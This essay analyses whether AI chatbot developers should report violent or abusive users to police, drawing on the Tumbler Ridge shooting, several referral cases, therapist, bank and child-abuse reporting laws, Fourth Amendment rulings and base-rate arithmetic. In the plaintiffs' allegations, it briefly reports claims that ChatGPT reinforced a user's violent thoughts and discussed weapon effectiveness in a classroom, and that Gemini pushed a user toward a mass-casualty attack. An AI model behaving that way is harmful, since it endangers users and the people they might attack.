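OpenAI still appears not to refer cases of self-harm to the police. Its April 2026 post doesn't repeat its earlier statement that it was not doing so, but mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. When users seem likely to hurt themselves, ChatGPT offers local crisis services, encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

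OpenAI has become more willing to contact families. It may notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's if software and human reviewers both detect signs of acute distress. The parent does not see the conversations. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the adult might need extra support.

OpenAI has since started to alert families in cases of violence too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun or talk to the child, and a mistaken alert to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit. But a relative can also be the intended victim. The Tumbler Ridge attack began with the killing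 of the attacker's mother and half-brother.

### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI admits

The main source for OpenAI's side of the case is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, just over two weeks after the attack (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025. Reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because, in O'Leary's words, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

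On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to a school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. Twenty-seven people were injured, according to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's newspaper column on the resulting lawsuits.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the second account to the police. The ban had failed to keep her off ChatGPT and had made her harder to watch, because the company no longer knew which account was hers.

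O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under its newer criteria if it discovered the account today. This is a significant admission, but the people who made that judgement already knew about the attack. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts from 2025 meet the newer criteria, and what became of those users.

O'Leary also writes in the letter that OpenAI changed its criteria "several months" earlier, which would have been before the attack. O'Leary mentions no review of accounts already banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI had reviewed its past bans for violence when it changed the criteria, it might have referred Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. A developer that lowers its threshold has good reason to recheck the cases that fell just below the old one.

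OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, better detect returning users and regularly review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and students and school staff filed another 30 in September. The government of British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking to recover some of the public costs of the attack and to get a court order changing how the company handles violent conversations.

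The most serious allegation is that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. It says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher threshold for referring a user to the police. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that reinforced the user's violent thoughts. *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, cites reports that ChatGPT discussed with her how a particular shotgun would perform in a crowded classroom.

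As 정 points out, nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. Judge Corley's order of 3 December to release most of the conversations should help settle how specific they were. The plaintiffs will also need OpenAI's internal records to find out who decided against a referral.

The hardest of these questions is whether a report would have prevented the attack. In June 2025 the police could have visited her, looked into her access to guns or sought a mental health assessment. How much a referral would have added depends on what they already knew about her. In October 2026 US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack. If that charge is true and the two were already in contact in June 2025, an investigation then might have uncovered more than OpenAI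 could see in her chats. But if she had no firm plan at the time, officers might have spoken to her and taken no further action.

The case shows a problem with the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who had judged her intentions perfectly could still have said that no attack was imminent. The word makes sense in a rule about emergencies, such as the US exception that lets providers disclose messages when someone's life is in danger, but it fits badly with mass shootings that people plan over months. OpenAI has kept the word but relaxed what a user must reveal about timing, so its reviewers now have to decide whether violence is imminent in conversations that may contain no date.

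A company's own reporting threshold also does not determine what the law requires. 정 observes that the courts will have to decide whether OpenAI's threshold matched its legal duty of care. The column adds that developers may face a negligence claim if they don't report a user and a privacy claim if they do. In Korea, for example, no statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes, and a company that voluntarily discloses a user's chats could face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to satisfy the privacy law.

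### Four referrals and their outcomes

OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI for threatening a former girlfriend, and he later received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went. Berrien, in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, describes him as a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who thought he was venting in private. The police knew from the referral whom he was threatening and when he planned to act. They also found anonymous messages he had been sending her, so they did not have to judge from the chats alone whether he was serious.

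The Brazilian case is less clear. On 19 June 2026 police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in rural Espírito Santo. Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) reported that he had written to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, summarises a later report, based on the BBC's, that he had discussed this for two months and had also talked about attacking police officers. After 54 days in custody, he went home on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

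The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, investigators saw less than OpenAI's own reviewers, who are supposed to read the surrounding conversation. A user's messages can be misleading without the replies. For example, a user who types "yes, and then the police arrive" could be continuing a plan he had described or a story the chatbot had suggested, and investigators would need the chatbot's reply to tell which.

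OpenAI might have left out the replies for an innocent reason, such as to share as little personal data as possible. But it also has an interest in withholding them, because plaintiffs could cite a reply that encouraged violence as evidence against the company, as the families from Tumbler Ridge are trying to do. A developer that chooses which parts of a conversation to send is choosing evidence about its own conduct as well as the user's. A priest who reports an abuser has much less of a conflict of interest, since his own advice is rarely a cause of the crime.

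The farmer's case also had to pass through several agencies. According to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), the provider passed the data to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the state's cybercrime police made the arrest. The local journalist Cruz also traces the case to OpenAI and the FBI in *Suspeito é preso por usar ChatGPT para planejar morte do filho* (2026). This route takes time, and each agency may know less than the last about how OpenAI assessed the risk. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada would shorten the route there.

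The other two referrals came from Anthropic. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both, drawing on press accounts of the police documents. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company reported him to San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. When the newspaper published its story on 4 September, the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

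Nearly four days is a long time if a man with a rifle is about to attack an office. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the delay came before a person read the messages. The case is also not good evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against strangers, because the company was itself the target, and any business is likely to call the police when its staff receive a death threat.

The Florida case, six weeks later, is more informative. Early on a Saturday, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them because they were so severe, and the company then reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge.

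She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. That may well be true, and it would explain why she wrote the messages, but the police can't tell from it whether she meant them, since people write both real plans and passing fantasies in diaries. Her messages were alarming because they included both a named target and a gun, and officers could at least check whether the gun existed.

In three of these four cases, the user or a lawyer has disputed what the words meant or denied guilt, and only the Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend has been sentenced. The other referrals may still have been justified, because someone questioned by police may drop a real plan, and police cannot easily prove that they prevented a crime. For the same reason, a developer cannot count a referral as a success just because no crime followed.

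### What other developers disclose

Anthropic appears to follow the same order as OpenAI, with software first, people second and the police last, but it has said less about how it decides. Brinsa notes that its policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold. They also don't cover what happens to alarming conversations that it does not refer. OpenAI's documents show that it refers imminent and credible risks of harm to others, but Anthropic's documents don't include an equivalent test.

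Without a published threshold, it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic applies a consistent policy or judges each case individually. If it reports one person who threatens a sheriff's office and not another, nobody outside the company can check whether the second threat was less credible. Publishing the exact test would help some dangerous users stay below it, which could justify keeping the details secret. That risk hardly justifies keeping the general standard secret, since OpenAI has published its own and continues to find people who meet it.

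The most detailed public claim about Google comes from a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, who killed himself on 2 October 2025. The suit says Gavalas had developed a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. According to Lior, the suit also claims that Google flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and did not restrict it.

If the claim is true, Google's software raised a flag more than once a day. That doesn't show that anyone at Google knew he was in danger, because the flags may have gone unread. A single flag for sensitive content could mean almost anything, including a question about a news story, but a series of 38 is a good reason for a person to look. OpenAI says its systems have become better at recognising warning signs that build up over one long conversation or several.

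According to press reports, the suit also alleges that Gemini pushed him towards a "mass casualty" attack near Miami International Airport, so he may also have been a danger to others. Under OpenAI's published policy, an imminent and credible risk to others would lead to a police referral, while a danger only to the user would lead to crisis services and, for an adult who had named one, a trusted contact. Either way, the lawsuit raises the question of whether a company that sees repeated warnings must act, and reporting to the police is only one option.

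Developers cannot run a comparable process on services whose conversations they cannot read, such as Meta's Incognito Chat. A ranking of companies by how many users they refer would therefore reflect which companies can read their users' chats as much as which have the most dangerous users.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed its total for the third quarter in a post on 30 October 2026. It claimed that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases. One was the Brazilian farmer's, and the other was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently against the man who threatened his former girlfriend.

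Two examples that a company picks from more than 200 are weak evidence about the rest. Police made an arrest in both, so they don't show how often officers found that a user posed no danger. One is also still in dispute, and the defence says that OpenAI withheld half of the conversation.

Rijo lists facts missing from OpenAI's post, including the countries involved, the kinds of threat and the number of arrests. Some of these gaps matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to make the current practice a legal duty.

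| Missing from the figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Conversations that people read | How much private material reviewers open for each referral |
| Users banned for violence but not referred | How many more reports a legal duty might produce |
| Arrests, charges and cases that police dropped | How often a referral identified a real danger |
| Countries and agencies | Whether the police who received a referral could act on it |
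| Totals for earlier quarters | Whether OpenAI refers more users since it relaxed its criteria |

The number of banned users is probably the most useful of these. A law that required a report whenever a reviewer found a credible threat would apply to some of the people OpenAI now bans without telling anyone. Such a law would change little if OpenAI bans 300 people a quarter for violence, but if it bans 30,000, the police could receive many times more reports than they do now.

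OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter are few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. They amount to roughly one user in a million, or fewer. Professionals in Western Australia, a state of about three million people, made 5,186 mandatory reports of child sexual abuse in a year. The two numbers measure different things, since a teacher must report a reasonable belief about past abuse, while OpenAI waits for an imminent danger. But the comparison suggests how much referrals could rise if a legislature gave developers a threshold as low as the one for teachers.

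A count of referrals also leaves out the people a developer failed to notice. Lior mentions the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, who allegedly had extensive conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon most effectively. A developer could double its referrals and still miss most users like him. To judge the system properly, someone would have to identify violent criminals who had used a chatbot and check how many of them the developer had flagged before their crimes.

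The same October post announced changes that will affect what reviewers see. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures may keep the chatbot from reinforcing an obsession, but they may also end the conversation before the user has revealed enough for a reviewer to judge the danger, or lead the user to switch to a service with less monitoring.

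OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, so it will largely decide which results the public sees.

Published totals would not show why a company stayed silent in a particular case, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families most want to know. 정 argues that developers should decide in advance who makes these choices and by what criteria, and should record the reasons in a form that nobody can alter later. A priest keeps no notes of a confession, so a court that wanted to know why he stayed silent would have to rely on his memory and willingness to speak. A developer could keep a dated record of every decision not to refer a user,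 which a court or regulator could read after an attack.

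## The reporting duties of therapists, internet companies and banks

Therapists, internet companies and banks already have to report some of what they learn about the people they serve. Like AI developers and unlike priests, therapists often hear about violence that has not happened yet, while internet companies and banks hold written records on millions of customers. Their duties differ most in how much they must know before they have to report, and only banks have to search for suspicious customers.

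| Who has the duty | Trigger | Knowledge needed | Whom to tell | Penalty for silence | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists in California | A serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim | The patient has communicated the threat | The victim and the police | Damages | No liability after reasonable efforts to warn |
| Online providers in the US | Apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or enticement | Actual knowledge | The national clearinghouse | Fines of up to $1 million | Immunity, except for misconduct such as malice or recklessness |
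| Internet services in Canada (2011 Act, as passed) | Use of the service for a child abuse material offence | Reasonable grounds to believe | The police | Fines of up to C$100,000 for a company that reoffends | No civil liability for good-faith reports |
| Hosting services in the EU | A suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Awareness of information that raises the suspicion | The authorities of the country concerned | Fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | No specific immunity |
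| Banks in the US | A suspicious transaction, usually above a set value | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect | A unit of the US Treasury | Fines, and prison for wilful violations | Immunity from customers' lawsuits |

### Therapists and the identifiable victim

The therapist's duty to protect comes from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Lior recounts that Poddar's doctors decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. He then killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

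Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. People normally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient, and the courts hearing the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may have to decide whether an AI developer has a similar relationship with its users.

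Poddar's therapists told the police and left the rest to them, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, but this did not save Tarasoff. California's later statute therefore calls for reasonable efforts to reach the victim as well as the police. A developer would often struggle to do this, because a user who threatens "my ex" may never type her surname or phone number. The police can usually find her more easily, as they did in the Florida case.

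The California legislature also narrowed the duty in 1985. A therapist is now liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The patient need not have named the victim. The court's opinion describes an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily have identified, although Lior writes that Poddar had named Tarasoff.

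The requirement of an identifiable victim can exclude very dangerous people. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in county custody had said that he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a neighbour's young son. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened any particular child. Under the same rule, a developer might have no duty when a user says he will attack "a school" but does not say which one. Washington State's Supreme Court held more broadly in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that a psychiatrist may owe a duty to people a patient foreseeably endangers, even if the patient never named them as targets.

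California's narrower rule would be easier for a developer to follow, because a company's reviewers can tell whether a user has typed a threat against someone. They have no established professional standard for what they "should have determined", and Lior doubts that even trained therapists can predict violence accurately.

### Internet companies and child abuse material

The US statute *Reporting requirements of providers* (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) already requires online providers to report any apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they have actual knowledge of it. If the facts indicate only that someone may be planning such an offence, or that one is imminent, reporting is optional. The therapist's duty, by contrast, concerns only future violence.

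A written admission can trigger the US reporting duty, but only for some forms of child abuse.

- One says that he photographed himself abusing a boy. Producing such images is a listed offence, so the company must report him once it knows.
- Another says that he used a messaging app to persuade a 13-year-old to meet him for sex. The company must report this too, because U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added enticement and child sex trafficking to the list.
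- The third says that he has been abusing his partner's daughter at home and has never taken a picture. Unless some other listed offence is involved, the company has no duty to report him under section 2258A.

The third child may be in the most danger. The gap probably exists because federal criminal law leaves most abuse inside the home to the states. It would be odd to copy it deliberately in a reporting law for AI developers.

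The 2024 Act also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. A repeat offence can cost a large provider $1 million. The fines apply only to knowing and wilful failures, not to careless ones.

The duty may not cover chatbots, although it appears to. Congress defined "provider" using the same categories of service as in the Stored Communications Act. Judge Corley found in December 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that this Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that the Act does not apply, a developer could argue that section 2258A does not bind it either.

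OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of child abuse material between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That was 69 per cent more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it counts supplementary reports too, so these figures are not counts of offenders. The increase could come from more users, more abuse or better detection.

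OpenAI's reports of child exploitation material far outnumber its police referrals for violence, partly because images are easier to find. The company compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material, and no comparable library exists for murder plans. It also runs a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn to find new material, and it reports users who request such material. The law probably also influences what companies look for. Tim Marple recalled in The Star that when he worked at OpenAI, its investigators mainly contacted the police about child exploitation material, as federal law required.

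Section 2258A leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion". The provider may include the whole conversation and the user's location and payment details, or much less. Giving AI developers the same discretion would not solve the problem that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer described, where investigators allegedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A law on reporting conversations would need to require developers to send both.

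Canada's equivalent, as Parliament passed it in 2011, applies to anyone who provides an internet service to the public. Providers must notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used their service to commit a child abuse material offence. If someone tells them of a web address where such material may be available, they must report the address to a designated organisation. Canadian criminal law counts some written descriptions as child abuse material, so the duty could cover certain sexual stories that users write with a chatbot. The Act does not apply to planned shootings, so it did not require OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

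### Europe's Article 18

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, comes much closer to a general duty to report dangerous users. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. It must also hand over all the relevant information it has, so leaving out the chatbot's replies would be difficult to justify.

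Article 18 does not require the danger to be imminent. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had lived in France and Article 18 had applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would only have had to decide whether her conversations raised a suspicion that she was likely to commit a violent crime. This much lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report her, along with many people who would never have hurt anyone.

Whether Article 18 covers chatbots depends on whether they count as hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. The user's own messages in a saved chat history seem to fit that definition. The chatbot's replies fit less well, because the developer's model writes them. A developer could also argue that storage is incidental to the service it sells. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it presumably accepts that the Act covers some of its services.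 But the Act could cover its search feature and the custom chatbots that users publish without covering private chats.

The Act does not specify whether a company becomes "aware" of a conversation when software flags it or only when a person reads it. Article 8 bars member states from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store. So a European developer must report what it comes across, but the Act does not require it to read everyone's chats to find more.

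### Banks and their millions of reports

Marple thinks chatbot companies should have to file reports like the ones banks file about suspicious transactions. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money, is designed to evade the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The minimum transaction value has long been $5,000 in most cases.

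Suppose a café owner who usually deposits $2,000 a week brings in $9,500 in cash on three consecutive days. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the deposits look designed to stay just below that limit. The bank normally has 30 days to report the suspicious deposits to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury, even if it does not know where the money came from. It must not tell the café owner about the report.

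A trigger this low produces many reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of reports led law enforcement to follow up with the bank.

The 4 per cent figure probably understates how useful the reports are. Banks want lighter rules, and they often cannot tell when an investigator has used a report, because agencies can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In a 2020 US Government Accountability Office study, most of the federal law enforcement staff surveyed said they had used bank reports in investigations. A report nobody reads today may also help to trace a fraudster's money three years later, but a report about a planned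 shooting cannot help prevent it unless someone reads it before the attack.

Banks also have an incentive to file too many reports, because a customer can't sue a bank over a pointless report, but a bank that misses a money launderer may face a large fine. Lawyers call this defensive filing. An AI company in the same position would have good reason to report every violent passage it could not confidently identify as fiction.

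Banks must monitor transactions for suspicious activity as well as report it. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after prosecutors found that it had failed to automatically monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. A chatbot law that copied the bank rules in full would require developers to scan all users' conversations.

### How a duty to report can reward not looking

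Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for child abuse material. This protects privacy, but it also lets a company reduce its legal risk by knowing less about what its users do.

Suppose two developers offer similar chatbots. One reviews 1,000 flagged conversations a day and finds 20 credible admissions of abuse. If a law like section 2258A covered such admissions, the developer would have to report all 20, and its managers would risk a fine if they knowingly failed to report one. The other developer switches off its classifier and reviews no conversations. It may have just as many abusers among its users, but it would have no duty to report any of them.

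The number of reports a company makes depends heavily on how hard it looks for child abuse material. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports and Google made almost 1.5 million, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The gap is too large to be explained by child abusers avoiding Apple's products. Apple had dropped a plan to scan photos users upload to its cloud storage after an outcry over privacy.

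Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that serious harm occurs on these platforms. That would help against a company that sees alarming flags on an account and orders its staff not to open them, but less against one that never installed a classifier. American courts usually find wilful blindness only where someone believed that a particular fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that knows some of its 500 million users must be dangerous does not believe that any particular user very probably is.

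Companies have other reasons to look for dangerous users, including their reputation, the safety of their staff and the risk of lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI and Anthropic scan for violence although no US statute clearly requires it. A badly designed reporting duty could weaken those motives by penalizing companies over what their scans find.

### Why the United States cannot simply order a search

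A US law that required internet companies to search their own servers could turn those searches into government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches its servers on its own initiative, but it does apply if the company acts as the government's agent.

The main precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railway companies to test some employees for drugs and alcohol and allowed them to test others. The government conceded that the required tests made the companies its agents. The Court held that the optional tests could do so too, because the government had encouraged and taken part in the testing.

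Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, applied this reasoning to chatbots when he rejected Marple's proposal. He told The Star that companies required to act on the police's behalf might become government agents, which would turn the investigations they do now into unconstitutional searches. His objection is strong against a duty to search, but much weaker against a duty to report what a company already knows.

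The case most often cited on this point is *United States v. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016). AOL's filter recognised one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email as child pornography. AOL stopped the email and sent it to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images without a warrant. Writing for a federal appeals court, Gorsuch held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, because Congress had given it funding, duties and law enforcement powers that no private citizen has. He also held that its analyst had gone beyond what AOL had already found.

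The ruling did not make AOL an agent of the state. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit said the first decision had left "hard questions" open, including whether Ackerman had lost his privacy rights by handing his email to a company. The court let his conviction stand because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

Later courts have almost all treated the companies themselves as private. In *State v. Rauch Sharak*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in February 2026, Google had found child abuse images in a man's account, an employee had looked at them, and the company had reported him. The court found that Google was not a government agent, mainly because the police had played no part until Google reported him, Google had its own business reasons for keeping such images off its service, and section 2258A says that providers need not search. The court added that laws merely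 encouraging scanning are not enough to make a company an agent.

Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, uses the phrase "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching" to sum up how the American scheme satisfies the Fourth Amendment. A law that ordered developers to scan chats would remove one of the Wisconsin court's main reasons and weaken another. A law that punished developers for failing to find what they "ought" to have known from conversations nobody had opened might have the same effect, even if it never mentioned searches.

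The search could still be legal if the company were a government agent. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because they served public safety. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police without the patients' consent. A scan designed to report chatbot users to the police looks more like the hospital's programme. If a court found a legally required scan unconstitutional, prosecutors could lose the evidence, and a man who had admitted to abusing a child might go free as a result.

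### Flags that nobody has read

The Fourth Amendment also affects what the police may do with an automated flag. They may normally repeat a company's search without a warrant if they go no further than the company did. Courts disagree about whether a computer's match counts as such a search when no employee has opened the file. *United States v. Brillhart*, a July 2026 appeals court decision quoted in the legal blog post *CA11*, held that it does. Two other federal appeals courts have held the same, and three have held that it does not.

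The *Brillhart* court relied on the near-certainty of the match, since a Google employee had already viewed an identical image and the software only recognised the copy. A flag on a conversation lacks that certainty, because a classifier only estimates how likely the words are to be dangerous, and no employee has read the same conversation before. Even under the *Brillhart* approach, police who received an unread chat from a developer would probably need a warrant or an emergency to open it. Human review before a referral would therefore help a prosecution as well as reduce mistakes.

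Banks avoid most of these difficulties because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to privacy in their bank records. It reasoned that customers had voluntarily given the information to the bank. The same argument could apply to chats, and Judge Stein used similar language when he ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them in a civil case.

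But the U.S. Supreme Court has become less willing to extend that reasoning to digital services. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained a man's phone location history from Google. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026) have since asked the Court whether a user who accepts terms allowing a company to review and disclose files also lets the government search those files without a warrant. A federal appeals court had ruled against their client in May. If the Supreme Court takes the case and rules for him, a chatbot law modelled on the bank rules will be even harder to defend, since a conversation usually reveals far more about a person than a deposit does.

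### Which duty fits which disclosure

Section 2258A is the best starting point for a duty to report past crimes against children. It places the duty on the company, requires actual knowledge and sends reports to a specialist body, whereas under Queensland's offence an individual reviewer could go to prison for failing to report. Legislators would need to extend section 2258A to credible written admissions of abuse, so that companies also have to report abusers who took no photographs. They would have less reason to include past crimes against adults, who can usually decide for themselves whether to go to the police.

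For planned crimes, the therapist's duty is a better precedent than the confession laws because it concerns future violence and requires reasonable care. That can mean referring the case to the police or warning a parent about a teenager who has access to a gun. California requires an identifiable victim, which suits threats against a former partner. The requirement would need to be widened for mass attacks, perhaps to include an identifiable place such as a named school. Article 18 already covers both kinds of threat, but a duty to report every suspicion would send the police many more weak cases.

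None of these reporting duties suits a user who is a danger only to themselves. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), and Article 18 applies only to suspected crimes. But therapists owe suicidal patients ordinary professional care, which may involve a safety plan, a call to a relative or a hospital admission. If developers owed a similar duty of care, the Gavalas case would depend on what Google did to help him after the alleged flags on his account.

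## How many reports would be wrong

Hardly any chatbot users are planning to kill someone, so even a very accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not. Human reviewers can remove most of these mistakes, but a law that punishes failure to report gives them a reason to report more doubtful cases. A much larger share of reports would be correct for more common harms, including the child abuse that confession laws cover.

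### The quantities and the formula

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous users whom a detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless users whom it leaves alone.
- The base rate is the share of all users who are dangerous.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.

Anyone who knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate can calculate the positive predictive value:

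positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares searching for rare dangers to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### A billion users and 100 planned attacks

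Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning a mass attack, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.99 per cent. The detector would flag 90 of the attackers, but it would also flag one in 10,000 of the other users, which is about 100,000 people. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

Employees then read the flagged conversations. If they refer 90 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of the harmless users to the police, that makes 81 attackers and 100 harmless people, so 45 per cent of referrals are right. This is a large improvement, but employees must read 100,000 conversations and correctly dismiss 999 out of every 1,000 harmless users. At OpenAI, a tiny group already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late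 To Help*.

Now suppose a new law punishes the company for failing to report, and its reviewers become more cautious. They report 95 per cent of the attackers and 2 per cent of the harmless users, or about 86 attackers and 2,000 harmless people, so only 4 per cent of the reports are right. The police learn about four or five more attackers than before and receive 1,900 more mistaken reports. That is about 420 mistaken reports for each additional attacker, compared with about 23 per attacker across all the reports.

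The result changes when the harm is more common. Suppose 10,000 of the billion users truthfully admit in a chat to abusing a child, and the detector and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

| | 100 planned attacks | 10,000 admissions of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 of about 100,000 (0.09%) | 9,000 of about 109,000 (8%) |
| Correct referrals, no penalty for silence | 81 of 181 (45%) | 8,100 of 8,200 (99%) |
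| Correct referrals, with a penalty | 86 of about 2,090 (4%) | 8,550 of 10,550 (81%) |

The penalty adds the same 1,900 mistaken reports in both cases, but in the second case there are also thousands of correct ones. A reporting duty would therefore be most accurate for the disclosures most like those a priest hears, provided that reviewers can recognise a true admission as reliably as a real plan.

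Signs of suicidal planning are more common still. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. About 93 per cent of the example detector's flags would be correct, even without human review. But a correct flag would mean only that the user had expressed such thoughts, and far fewer of these users will attempt suicide.

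No police force could visit more than a million people a week, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) identified no company that refers such cases to the police. A mistaken suggestion to call a crisis line does the user very little harm.

### What the example leaves out

The example counts users, but detectors usually classify messages or conversations. If a harmless user has 100 conversations a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag that year is about 1 per cent. Among a billion such users, about ten million would be falsely flagged each year.

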